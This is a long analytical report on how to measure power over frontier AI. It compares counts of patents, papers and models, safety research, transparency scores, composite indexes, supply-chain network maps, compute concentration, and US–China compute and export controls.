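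China received almost three-quarters of the AI patents granted in 2024, but countries have different standards for granting patents. The United States is well ahead in citations from later patents, which analysts often treat as a sign of influence. Part of its lead comes from the age of its patents. The citation figures go back to patents from 2010, and the United States still received 43 percent of grants in 2015, so its patents have had longer to collect citations. Age doesn't explain the whole lead, because when patents in the index are compared over the same number of years after publication, 19 percent of American ones never receive a citation, compared with 44 percent of Chinese ones.

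Inventors mostly cite patents from their own country. American filings cite Chinese patents much more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. Different citation habits seem a more likely explanation for this gap than Chinese inventors having the greater influence.

A patent, unlike a paper, gives its owner a legal right to stop others from using an invention, but how much control this brings depends on the invention. One of the index's examples is a Chinese patent on using machine learning to divide computing resources among the services in a cluster. Its owner could perhaps make a competitor's data centre a little less efficient, but could hardly prevent anyone from training a dangerous model.

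The list of the 100 most-cited papers is more selective. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each, so the national totals add up to more than 100. Between 2021 and 2024, the American total fell from 64 to 46 while the Chinese total rose from 33 to 41.

The index relies on Epoch AI's database for notable models. Epoch AI's staff include a model if they judge that it advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or attracted many citations, and the list keeps changing as they add models. The index chapter gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter gives 59 and 35, though the ratio is about five to three in both.

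Training a notable model usually takes a company with a lot of compute, and American companies own most of the world's AI chips. That is probably the main reason the United States leads this count and not the count of papers. (The lead in numbers is much wider than the lead in quality: in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).)

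The model count ranks companies differently from both compute and revenue. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, the Chinese company Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and Meta 3. Meta's laboratory was using about a million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, but it released fewer notable models than the South Korean electronics group LG, which had four. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue a few months later despite having released far fewer models. The count is higher for a company that releases many versions of a model than for one that spends a year on a single very capable system.

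### Responsible AI: 788 papers, then 394

A count restricted to safety research ought to be a better indicator of influence on safety. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) searches for relevant keywords in papers accepted by six leading AI conferences. It found 788 responsible-AI papers from the United States and 322 from China for 2024, compared with 394 and 812 for 2025. The total for all countries rose from 1,278 to 1,521, so the share of papers with US involvement fell from 62 percent to 26 percent.

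Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications. That lead doesn't explain much, since China already had it in 2024, when the United States had more than twice as many responsible-AI papers. Oddly, the American count also fell by exactly half. That may be a coincidence, but anyone using the figures should first check that the keywords and the method of assigning papers to countries were the same in both years.

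Even if the figures are right, American influence over AI safety did not halve in 2025. The five laboratories in the voting example are all American, and they kept the same power to decide which safeguards their models have. A single year's value is close to useless if it can change this much while influence stays roughly the same. Adding several years together would be more sensible, and the United States has the largest total for 2019 to 2025.

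Even a stable count of "responsible AI" papers would cover privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety, which accounted for 641 of the 2025 papers. It would include a study of bias in lending, which has little bearing on whether somebody can steal a frontier model. The count also leaves out anything a company publishes only on its own website.

### Whose ideas went into the largest language models

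Another approach is to identify whose ideas developers used in their finished models. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) did this as part of comparing leading companies on three kinds of data.

One study collected 66,175 papers published by 23 companies from 2010 to mid-2023, and counted the citations each paper received in its year of publication and the next three. Google and Microsoft had the most papers and citations in total. Ranking companies by citations per author gave a different order, with OpenAI at 96 per year, DeepMind at 47, the Chinese company SenseTime at 37 and Microsoft at 26. Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth by number of papers but much lower by citations per author.

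These figures needed major corrections. The database had listed a reprint of a famous 2012 paper on image recognition as OpenAI's work because one of its authors later worked there. The reprint had more than 18,000 citations, nearly as many as all of OpenAI's own papers combined. The database had also left out about half of OpenAI's work. When the researchers added 82 missing papers, OpenAI's citations per author fell from 163 to 96.

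The compute comparison used the largest training run that each company had made public. OpenAI's GPT-4 came first with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as Google's PaLM 2 and five times as many as Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic was too new to appear in the publication figures, so anyone who relied on papers in 2023 would have missed the developer of what was probably the third-largest training run in history.

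The third part is the most relevant to influence. The researchers used a survey of language models to list 26 innovations that came at least partly from companies, such as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. They traced each innovation to the earliest paper they could find and checked which of the ten largest publicly documented language models used it.

| Company | Innovations | Uses in the ten models | Uses per innovation |
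| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

Each company's innovations had about four uses on average, so counting uses gave nearly the same result as counting innovations. The ranking depends on close judgement calls, some of which Cottier and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". If they had not counted prompting a model with examples as an innovation, Meta would have ranked above OpenAI. They also had trouble deciding who invented pre-normalization, a change to the Transformer that makes training more stable. They credited a paper by Meta's researchers, but one developer that used the technique had cited OpenAI and Google instead.

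More fundamentally, the method doesn't separate a company's use of its own ideas from use by others. One of the ten models was Google's, and two were Meta's. When Google builds a model on the Transformer, it raises its own score without influencing any other developer. None of the ten models was OpenAI's, so all 19 uses of its ideas were by other developers, which makes its score a better sign of influence than Google's or Meta's.

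The credit also stays with the company when the inventor leaves. Nine of Google's 14 innovations come from papers that Noam Shazeer, now at OpenAI, wrote or co-wrote. Google's score reflects what its staff invented years ago, so it is weak evidence of which company will have the next such idea.

Since 2023, Google has merged its other AI laboratory with DeepMind, so a new comparison would count them together. Anthropic, which was too new to measure then, now leads in revenue. Chinese companies trailed on most of the study's measures, but Alibaba ranked third in notable models in 2025. Meta, one of the study's three leaders, is now well down that ranking.

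The analysis of innovations would also be much harder to repeat today. Cottier and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because OpenAI and Google had not published enough about how they built them. The ten largest documented models were therefore not the ten largest models even then, and far fewer frontier developers now publish enough to be included.

### One safety method and its uptake

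Of the innovations on the list, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the clearest origin in safety research. It trains a system towards a goal that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. People pick the better answer from each of many pairs produced by a model. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores more highly.

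In 2017, Paul Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for reinforcement learning from human feedback and tested it on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions in a 2022 paper, and used it in ChatGPT late that year. Anthropic published its own version in 2022, and Meta described using it for Llama 2 in 2023. Within about six years, the method had spread to most of the leading American developers. In a count of publications, the 2017 paper has the same weight as any one of the 641 security and safety papers from 2025.

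Uptake is a much better sign of influence than volume, but it still doesn't give Dahl's M, the change in probability that an actor brings about. Other developers might have arrived at something similar without the 2017 paper, since training a system on human judgements is a fairly natural idea. They also had a commercial reason to adopt it, because it made their models more useful to customers. The spread of RLHF is therefore weak evidence that a developer could get its rivals to adopt a safeguard that loses them sales. (Company safety policies, which have also spread from one developer to others, are a harder test because they can delay a release.)

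Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who wrote the 2017 paper with four others, later co-founded Anthropic. An adoption count would include Anthropic's use of the method as OpenAI's influence on a competitor, even though some of the same people were continuing their own work at a new company.

The inventors of RLHF shaped how developers adjust their models' behaviour, but they don't control which safeguards each developer builds in. Each developer decides which answers its raters should prefer, so one can use RLHF to train a model to refuse questions about weapons, while another can use it to train a model to answer them.

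### What companies no longer publish

Counts of papers and ideas work only if developers disclose their research. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and made the code fully open for only four. In 2020, roughly as many notable models had open code as had unreleased code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models.

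Secrecy makes counts of adopted ideas less accurate, because inventors get no credit for ideas they don't publish and outsiders can't tell whether a secretive developer has adopted someone else's idea. Both errors are largest for frontier companies, whose influence matters most for risk.

Some evidence suggests that companies are also publishing less of their important research. Industry had 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. This evidence is indirect, because papers that companies write with universities are counted separately. Google alone appeared on seven of the top 100 in 2024, so at least one must have been a joint paper. Companies may be writing more of their best papers with academics instead of keeping them private. The 2024 ranking could also change as more citations come in.

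The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) concluded that transparency was improving, but the average fell to 40 in 2025.

Much of that fall comes from a change in which developers the index covers. Nine of them appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell only from 55 to 49. The nine did not move together, however:

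| Developer | 2024 score | 2025 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| IBM | 64 | 95 |

The 2025 edition also grouped its questions differently, so a change of five or six points may not reflect a real change. Meta's fall is too large for the regrouping to explain, and OpenAI's probably is too. IBM, the most open developer by a wide margin, is not at the frontier.

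A developer's visible research output can fall while its control grows. If it keeps a new training method secret, it alone decides how to use the resulting capabilities until rivals rediscover the method. If it publishes the method, it may influence more models, but it gives up its say over how other people build them. This is usually a good trade for a safety method, because keeping the method secret may give the developer a selling point but doesn't make other companies' models safer.

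### Who has the compute to do research

Research output also depends on compute. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tried to measure how much, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. In 2012, a neural network trained on graphics chips unexpectedly won a well-known image-recognition contest, and AI researchers suddenly needed far more computing power. The study compares what happened at AI conferences afterwards with an estimate of what would have happened without this change, based on other computer science conferences, which it hardly affected.

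Ahmed and Wahed found that large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than predicted, and the 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer than predicted, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute these differences to unequal access to computing power, which they call the "compute divide".

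Unlike the other figures here, these are differences from what would otherwise have happened, as Dahl's definition requires. But they measure the effect of the whole turn to neural networks, of which compute was only one part. Large private datasets became more valuable at the same time, and companies hired professors away from universities. The study's evidence linking the gap to compute in particular comes from the wording of the papers, and it is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself.

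The study is six years old, and the divide now appears mainly in who builds models. Universities still write most AI papers and most of the highly cited ones, but they produced only one notable model on their own in 2025, compared with 87 from industry.

Careful work can make up for some of the shortage. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI built Olmo 3.1 Think with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI reports that the two models performed comparably on several benchmarks and credits better selection of Olmo's training data. But on a 2025 mathematics contest, Olmo scored 78 percent, while the larger models in the comparison all scored above 90 percent.

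A shortage of compute limits outsiders' ability to check some of a developer's claims more than others. Testing a finished model's answers takes little compute. HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford, covers models from nearly every major developer and matters such as social bias, self-harm and chemical weapons. It needs only the access that customers have. However, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, which is too narrow a range to show much about which is safer.

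If a developer says that a new training method made its model less deceptive, the direct test is to train the model again without the method and compare the two. Outsiders lack the code and the chips to do this for frontier models. They can try the method on a small model, but the result may not carry over to a large one. A government that wants a second opinion must buy a great deal of compute, ask a rival laboratory, or rely on outside experts to whom the developer has agreed to give access.

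## Combining the measures: indexes and maps of dependence

AI developers rank differently on compute, revenue and research output, so analysts often try to combine these measures. One way is a composite index, which turns several indicators into a single number for each company or country. Another is a network map, which shows who depends on whom.

### How an index is built

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) summarises a ten-step procedure for building an index, taken from a handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The result depends mostly on the steps for choosing the indicators, putting them on one scale, and weighting and adding them.

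Alder and Birch are two invented developers. Each of their scores is a percentage of a fixed ceiling, which is 2 million H100-equivalents for compute, $100 billion for revenue run rate and 50 for highly cited papers.

| | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | 1.6 million (80) | 0.8 million (40) |
| Revenue run rate | $40 billion (40) | $50 billion (50) |
| Highly cited papers | 15 (30) | 40 (80) |
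| Index, equal weights | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Index, half the weight on compute | 57.5 | 52.5 |

Birch leads if the three indicators have equal weights, but Alder leads if compute gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. Nobody has independently measured the two companies' power, so neither set of weights can be checked.

The choice of scale can also reverse the order. Many indexes give the lowest actor on each indicator 0 and the highest 100. Suppose compute keeps half the weight, and the index also includes a start-up with zero on every indicator. Alder then leads Birch by 79 to 75. Adding a cloud company that owns 4 million H100-equivalents, sells no models and publishes no papers lowers Alder's compute score from 100 to 40 and Birch's from 50 to 20. Birch now leads by 60 to 49, although nothing about either company has changed.

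*Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025), an index that compares the United States with regions of China, avoids this problem by scoring them all against fixed anchors, as in the table above. But the largest developers' compute grows severalfold each year, so a ceiling that looks high enough now will soon be too low.

Adding the scores assumes that strength on one indicator makes up for weakness on another. Birch's papers raise its total as much as extra chips would, but they wouldn't help it train a model it lacks the compute for. This is a serious flaw in a measure of control over outcomes, because an actor that can veto a decision doesn't need to be strong at anything else.

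Published indexes differ widely in what they include. *Quantifying the AI Gap* gives 20 percent of the weight to industry and the economy, 15 percent to technical performance, and 10 percent each to AI in science and social impact. Frontier models come under technical performance, so the systems that could do the most harm have a fairly small effect on the total. *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, from the telecoms trade publication Fierce Network, ranks China first and the United States tenth, while acknowledging that the United States dominates frontier AI and compute. It is meant to measure which countries can make productive use of AI and keep control of the infrastructure. That may be worth measuring, but the ranking would badly mislead a government looking for the country most likely to build a dangerous system.

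### National power and the winners of wars

Indexes of national power are much older than AI, so researchers can compare them with later events. *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* (Tellis, 2000), a RAND study, points out that some aggregate indicators had classified the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers. In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up, and Iraq's large army lost the Gulf War in about six weeks.

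The index political scientists have used most often is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It is the unweighted average of a state's share of the world total on six indicators: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A poor, populous country with shares of 24, 12, 3, 3, 6 and 18 percent would score 11.0 percent, while a rich one with 4, 7, 18, 16, 14 and 5 percent would score 10.7. The poor country scores higher because two of the indicators measure population directly, and a large population also helps a country raise a large army. The Soviet Union had a higher CINC score than the United States for most of its last two decades.

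Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that such measures count a country's resources without subtracting what it needs to sustain itself. A billion people produce a lot, but much of that output goes to feeding, governing and policing them. Beckley therefore distinguishes gross resources from net resources, the part left over for use against other states. Nobody has good records covering two centuries of how much countries spent on these needs, so he uses GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a rough substitute for net resources.

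Britain and China show how much difference this makes. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, China's economy in 1870 was worth about $190 billion in 1990 prices and Britain's about $100 billion. Income per person was about $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain. Multiplying each country's two figures puts Britain ahead by about three to one, which fits the history much better, since Britain had already beaten China in two wars by then.

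Beckley tested the measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over about 200 years, checking how often the side with more resources won. Net resources predicted the winners more accurately than GDP or CINC. He also reran recent studies from leading journals with his measure in place of theirs, and it fitted the data better in most of them.

The result is good evidence against counting population as pure strength, but weaker evidence for Beckley's explanation. Rich countries may win because they have better weapons and better-organised armies, whatever their upkeep costs. Recorded conflicts are also a selected sample, which may leave out cases where the stronger state had so much power that the weaker one gave way without fighting.

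Much of this doesn't carry over to AI. Wars usually have two sides and a winner, and there is a long list of past wars to study. There is no comparable list of decisions about AI safeguards that records the actors' resources beforehand and the result afterwards. Developers also aren't trying to defeat each other as armies are. Two of them may want the same safeguard, and one may get its way without any conflict. Frontier AI developers have existed for only a few years, so a formula that fitted every case so far could still fail on the next one.

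Subtracting commitments is still useful. OpenAI used 46 percent more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Anthropic puts a larger share of its compute into research and training. Counting only that share cuts OpenAI's lead to about 11 percent. This estimate is rough because the two companies' shares come from different periods. Compute used to serve customers also supports research by bringing in the revenue that pays for it. But compute for research and training is a closer measure than total compute of how soon each company could train its next model.

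The closest equivalent in AI to Beckley's test is a study of governments. *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, 2026) compared an index of how ready 193 governments are to use AI with four other sources, including a United Nations index of e-government and figures for broadband access. The five sources agreed closely. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently scores move together, was 0.93 out of 1, and a single underlying factor accounted for about 76 percent of the variation.

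Some of this agreement is to be expected. Rich countries tend to have good broadband, many graduates and well-run ministries, so almost any set of such indicators will agree. AI indexes also use each other as inputs. *Quantifying the AI Gap*, for example, includes the same government readiness index.

Countries with high readiness also did better on measures of governance and diplomatic capacity, which again included the UN e-government index. As a harder test, Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues checked whether a country's governance improved after its readiness rose. They compared countries with their own earlier scores between 2019 and 2023, and looked at what followed each country's first national AI strategy. The effects were small and statistically uncertain. Five years is a short time, and the UN publishes its index only every two years, so the study might well have missed a slow effect. But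 it doesn't support treating a high readiness score as diplomatic influence, and the researchers explicitly decline to do so.

### Describing power pair by pair

A national total also doesn't show where the capacity comes from. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) proposes measuring capacity and its source separately, by analogy with air power, where a country may fly many aircraft that it can't build. One measure would give a country's total capacity to run AI agents, in units of computing speed. Two others, each between 0 and 1, would give the proportion that comes from sovereign sources. The measures are notional, but they would at least distinguish a country that owns its data centres from one that rents the same capacity abroad.

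The AI Pluralism Index, presented in Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* (2025), comes closer to measuring control over outcomes. It rates AI providers on how far the people their systems affect can shape objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. The evidence comes from websites, code repositories, outside assessments and expert interviews, and Mushkani reports pilot results for several providers. It is one of the few indexes that covers safeguards. Its weakness is that public documents can show that a company held a consultation much more easily than that the consultation changed a decision.

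The AI Power Disparity Index, which Kim, Kuehnert, Lazar, Singh and Heidari proposed, would follow Dahl's definition most closely. Kim and colleagues consider it futile to look for a single number for a technology company's total power over everyone else. They would describe each actor A's power over each actor B by six items. Four come from Dahl: A's bases (its resources), its means of using them, the scope of B's behaviour that A can affect, and the degree, which is Dahl's M. The other two are the costs to A and to B.

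The lease between SpaceX and Anthropic makes a good test case because each company has some power over the other.

| | SpaceX over Anthropic | Anthropic over SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bases | The chips in Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | Payments that made up about a third of SpaceX's revenue |
| Means | Ending the lease, or threatening to | Ending the lease, or threatening to |
| Scope | How much Anthropic can train and how many customers it can serve | SpaceX's prices and how it uses the chips |
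| Degree | Probably high for capacity, low for safeguards | Probably high for short-term income, low for SpaceX's own models |
| Cost of using the power | Lost rent until another tenant arrives | Lost capacity, and more chips for a competitor |

A ranking by compute owned would put SpaceX far above Anthropic and leave out everything in the right-hand column. The table's entries are judgements based on the published terms, and the degrees are guesses.

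The table omits the cost to B because Kim and colleagues define it in two ways. Their text defines it as the cost of complying with A's demand, but their main diagram shows it as the cost of refusing. A's power over B rises with the cost of refusing and falls with the cost of complying. If SpaceX demanded an extra safety test, Anthropic could lose a large part of its compute by refusing, while complying might take only a few days' work, so SpaceX would have a lot of power. If SpaceX demanded that Anthropic stop selling its coding product, complying would be ruinous, and Anthropic would probably refuse and look for chips elsewhere. Anyone who fills in the index will need both costs.

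Kim and colleagues propose a design but report no measurements. They suggest starting with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. This gives 12 directed pairs and 72 entries. But it puts OpenAI, Nvidia and a five-person start-up in the same group, so it can't show whether one developer can influence another. They suggest that the final version might split the technology sector into ten actors. With the other three groups, that makes 156 pairs and 936 entries, or more if the index gives a separate degree for each thing that B might do.

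They recommend filling in the entries with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity helps here because a charity's representative might not want to contradict a company that funds the charity. But settled answers aren't necessarily correct, and most experts have no inside knowledge of why a developer changed its mind. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed index.

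### A map drawn from 13,000 documents

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) drew their map from information that companies and journalists had already made public. They started with 36 developers of large models. For each developer, a program searched Google month by month from November 2022 for pages about deals, partnerships, investments and similar matters. A language model then processed each page and listed the pairs of organisations the page described, with the type and direction of each relationship. By October 2026 the collection held more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the network had 4,520 actors and 37,472 ties.

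The researchers checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 and could no longer check the source for four. In the remaining case, the model was wrong about whether the relationship was established or only proposed.

A tie in this network is a reported relationship of one type between two organisations, in one direction and in one month. Ten articles about the same investment in the same month count once, but another article in the following month adds a new tie. Microsoft and OpenAI therefore have at least 134 ties: 48 for investment, 47 for partnership and 39 for supplying goods or services. A vital supplier whose contract was reported only once has a single tie. The number of ties does not depend on how much money is involved or how hard it would be to find a replacement.

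The choice of ranking matters as much here as the choice of weights in an index. Google has the most ties, with 1,345. OpenAI comes first on PageRank, which gives more credit for connections to well-connected actors. Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps downstream, with 1,817 to Google's 1,773. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC came first when Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by how far upstream they are, counting only the supply of goods and services.

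TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could hardly do without it. Yet in the part of the network that covers compute and hardware, Nvidia has 165 neighbours outside its own cluster of companies and TSMC has only 27. A company with a few very important customers looks minor in a count of connections. The United States and its federal agencies are at the other end of the upstream ranking because they appear as buyers in this part of the data. The ranking leaves out regulation, including a government's legal power to stop a sale or a release.

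The map is most useful for tracing particular dependencies. A reader can find within seconds, for example, that ByteDance accessed OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence, or that the lithography company ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral and gained a seat on its strategic committee. Each entry links to its source, so the reader can check whether the relationship is as close as the entry suggests.

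### Concentration in the same industry, from 0.03 to 0.22

Cen and colleagues also measured how concentrated the network is, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the actors' shares. The HHI is 1 when one actor has everything and 1/n when n actors have equal shares, so dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal actors that would be just as concentrated. Among ties between companies, the HHI is 0.054 for compute and hardware, equivalent to about 18 companies with equal shares, and 0.036 for models, equivalent to about 28.

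The shares of compute that the five leading laboratories used in December 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates, give a much higher figure:

0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100² ≈ 0.22

That is equivalent to about four and a half equal companies. American competition officials square percentages instead of fractions, so on their scale it would be about 2,200. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. But any market with only five companies scores at least 2,000, even if all five are equal, so counting only five companies guarantees a highly concentrated result whatever their shares.

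Epoch AI estimates that the five laboratories probably used between 37 and 45 percent of the world's AI compute at the time. If thousands of small users had the rest, the HHI for the whole world would be 0.22 multiplied by the square of the laboratories' share, or between 0.03 and 0.045. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because some of the other users are large.

Calculating the HHI by who owns the compute gives a different result. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* (2026) puts the five largest owners' share at 71 percent, including about a quarter for Google. If the other four held equal parts of the remaining 46 percent, the five companies would contribute 0.115 to the HHI. A less equal division would raise that figure.

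| What the shares measure | HHI | Equivalent number of equal actors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute used, five laboratories only | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Compute owned, whole world | at least 0.115 | at most 9 |
| Reported ties, compute and hardware | 0.054 | 18 |
| Reported ties, models | 0.036 | 28 |
| Compute used, whole world | at least 0.03 to 0.045 | at most 22 to 33 |

The network figures are low partly because a small customer's tie counts as much as a large one's. Cen and colleagues note that the measured concentration would probably be higher if the shares were shares of revenue. The arithmetic also limits how high the figures can go. Each tie has a company at both ends, and both must get credit for it for the shares to add up to 1. Suppose one supplier sold chips to all of the other 739 companies in the compute and hardware network, and those companies had no other ties. The supplier would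 be a complete monopolist but would have only half of the tie ends, so the HHI would be 0.25. A figure of 0.054 is therefore less reassuring than it would be in an ordinary market.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but the direction of the trend depends on the measure. The share of ties held by the top 10 percent of actors has risen since 2023, and so has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Cen and colleagues also report an upward trend in 1/HHI, which indicates falling concentration. All three can rise together when many small companies join a network, because the newcomers make it more unequal while diluting the largest companies' shares.

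Competition officials use the HHI to judge whether a merger might raise prices, but it is less suited to judging who could prevent a dangerous deployment. In the race models, a market with few developers can be safer because fewer of them have to agree to slow down. The HHI also does not depend on which laboratory has which share. If DeepMind's compute were at the bottom of the estimated range, DeepMind would lose half of its power to Anthropic in a vote weighted by compute, but the HHI of the five laboratories would still be 0.22.

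## States: export controls, supply-chain chokepoints and law

States are even harder to rank by compute than companies. Chinese companies run 30 percent of the world's AI computing hubs by one count, but own about 5 percent of its AI compute by another. Both figures can be right, since the first counts hubs and the second measures compute.

### Thirty-nine hubs and 5 percent

The 30 percent figure comes from the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu. Their paper *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty") distinguishes between where compute is located, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They studied nine public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, these companies had 132 hubs (clusters of large, connected data centres)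 with AI chips, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. GZERO Media reports that American companies operated 87 of the 132 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6.

The Oxford count gives every hub equal weight, regardless of size. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If all of it were in the 39 Chinese-run hubs, they would average 28,000 each. Google's 5 million spread over all 87 American-run hubs would average 57,000 each, without counting Amazon's or Microsoft's chips. The Oxford count also excludes data centres that aren't public clouds, such as Meta's and Colossus, and most of the largest of these are American.

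Epoch AI's figure is low for another reason. It covers chips that Chinese companies own through legal purchases or domestic production, so it omits smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Smuggling may have added about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would raise China's share to about 9 percent. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) recalls an estimate from April that rented compute made up more than a third of what Chinese companies used. That would bring the total to at least 2.6 million, or 13 percent of the world's compute. (This combines two groups' estimates from slightly different dates, so it is rough.)

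| What the count covers | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI hubs of nine cloud companies, by location | 20% | 17% |
| The same hubs, by operator | 66% | 30% |
| AI supercomputer capacity, by location | 75% | 15% |
| AI compute since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% |
| AI compute owned, end of 2025 | over 70% | just over 5% |
| AI compute used, with smuggled and rented chips | no figure | at least 13% |

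The supercomputer figures appear in *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar data on Chinese systems as lower bounds because China discloses little. The destination figures come from customs records and domestic production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and include chips that China makes itself.

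A data centre's location is a poor guide to who uses it, because customers can reach many of these systems over the internet (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). Location is also an incomplete guide to legal authority, because governments can claim jurisdiction over what their own companies do abroad as well as over what happens on their territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by value. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. Among projects with a known operator, the American share by value was 75 percent.

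That may give the US government legal power over a lot of compute in other countries. Whether it amounts to control depends, as Richardson and colleagues say, on enforcement power, whether the company cooperates, and existing international agreements.

### The case for governing compute

The most influential argument that compute gives governments leverage over AI comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms almost for free, without depriving anyone else of them. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes them governable.

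Specialised AI chips are detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of them in one place and a great deal of electricity. They are excludable because a seller can withhold them from a buyer, and quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Their supply chain is concentrated, so a government may need to deal with only a few companies to affect the whole market.

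A government could use these properties to see who is training large systems, steer chips towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, describes two ambitious enforcement mechanisms that do not exist yet. One is a chip that could connect at high speed to only a small number of others, which would make it useful for modest jobs but not for frontier training. The other is a cryptographic "start switch" that would require several parties' consent before a risky training run could begin.

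The paper identifies where this would fail. Better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so a threshold that catches every dangerous system today will miss some later. A few dangerous systems may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Controls also give people a reason to evade them. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues tell readers to be suspicious of that.

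Even if all four properties held perfectly, they would mainly affect whether and when somebody can train a system. An official could, for example, know exactly how many chips a laboratory has without knowing which requests its model refuses.

### What the export controls did to China's compute

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it lifted that restriction in July. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls further by agreeing to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming a refusal (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

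China's share of owned compute has fallen, according to Epoch AI. Export controls were meant to cause this, but the fall isn't good evidence that they worked. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and the big Chinese ones $102 billion. With a gap that large, China's share might have fallen even without the controls.

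Prices and rejected orders are more convincing evidence that the controls limited China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned every application without action. Companies that will pay up to double for chips, or try to order a million, would clearly have had more compute if the US government had let them buy it. By Dahl's measure M, the controls gave the US government real power over how many chips China got.

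China caused some of the shortage itself. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, presumably to help domestic chipmakers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A government that refuses chips when it is that far behind has decided that independence is worth the delay, so the seller has less power over it.

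### Six and a half months, or 39 points

The export controls were meant to slow Chinese AI by restricting access to chips. The gap between the best American and Chinese models looks small or moderate, depending on how it is measured.

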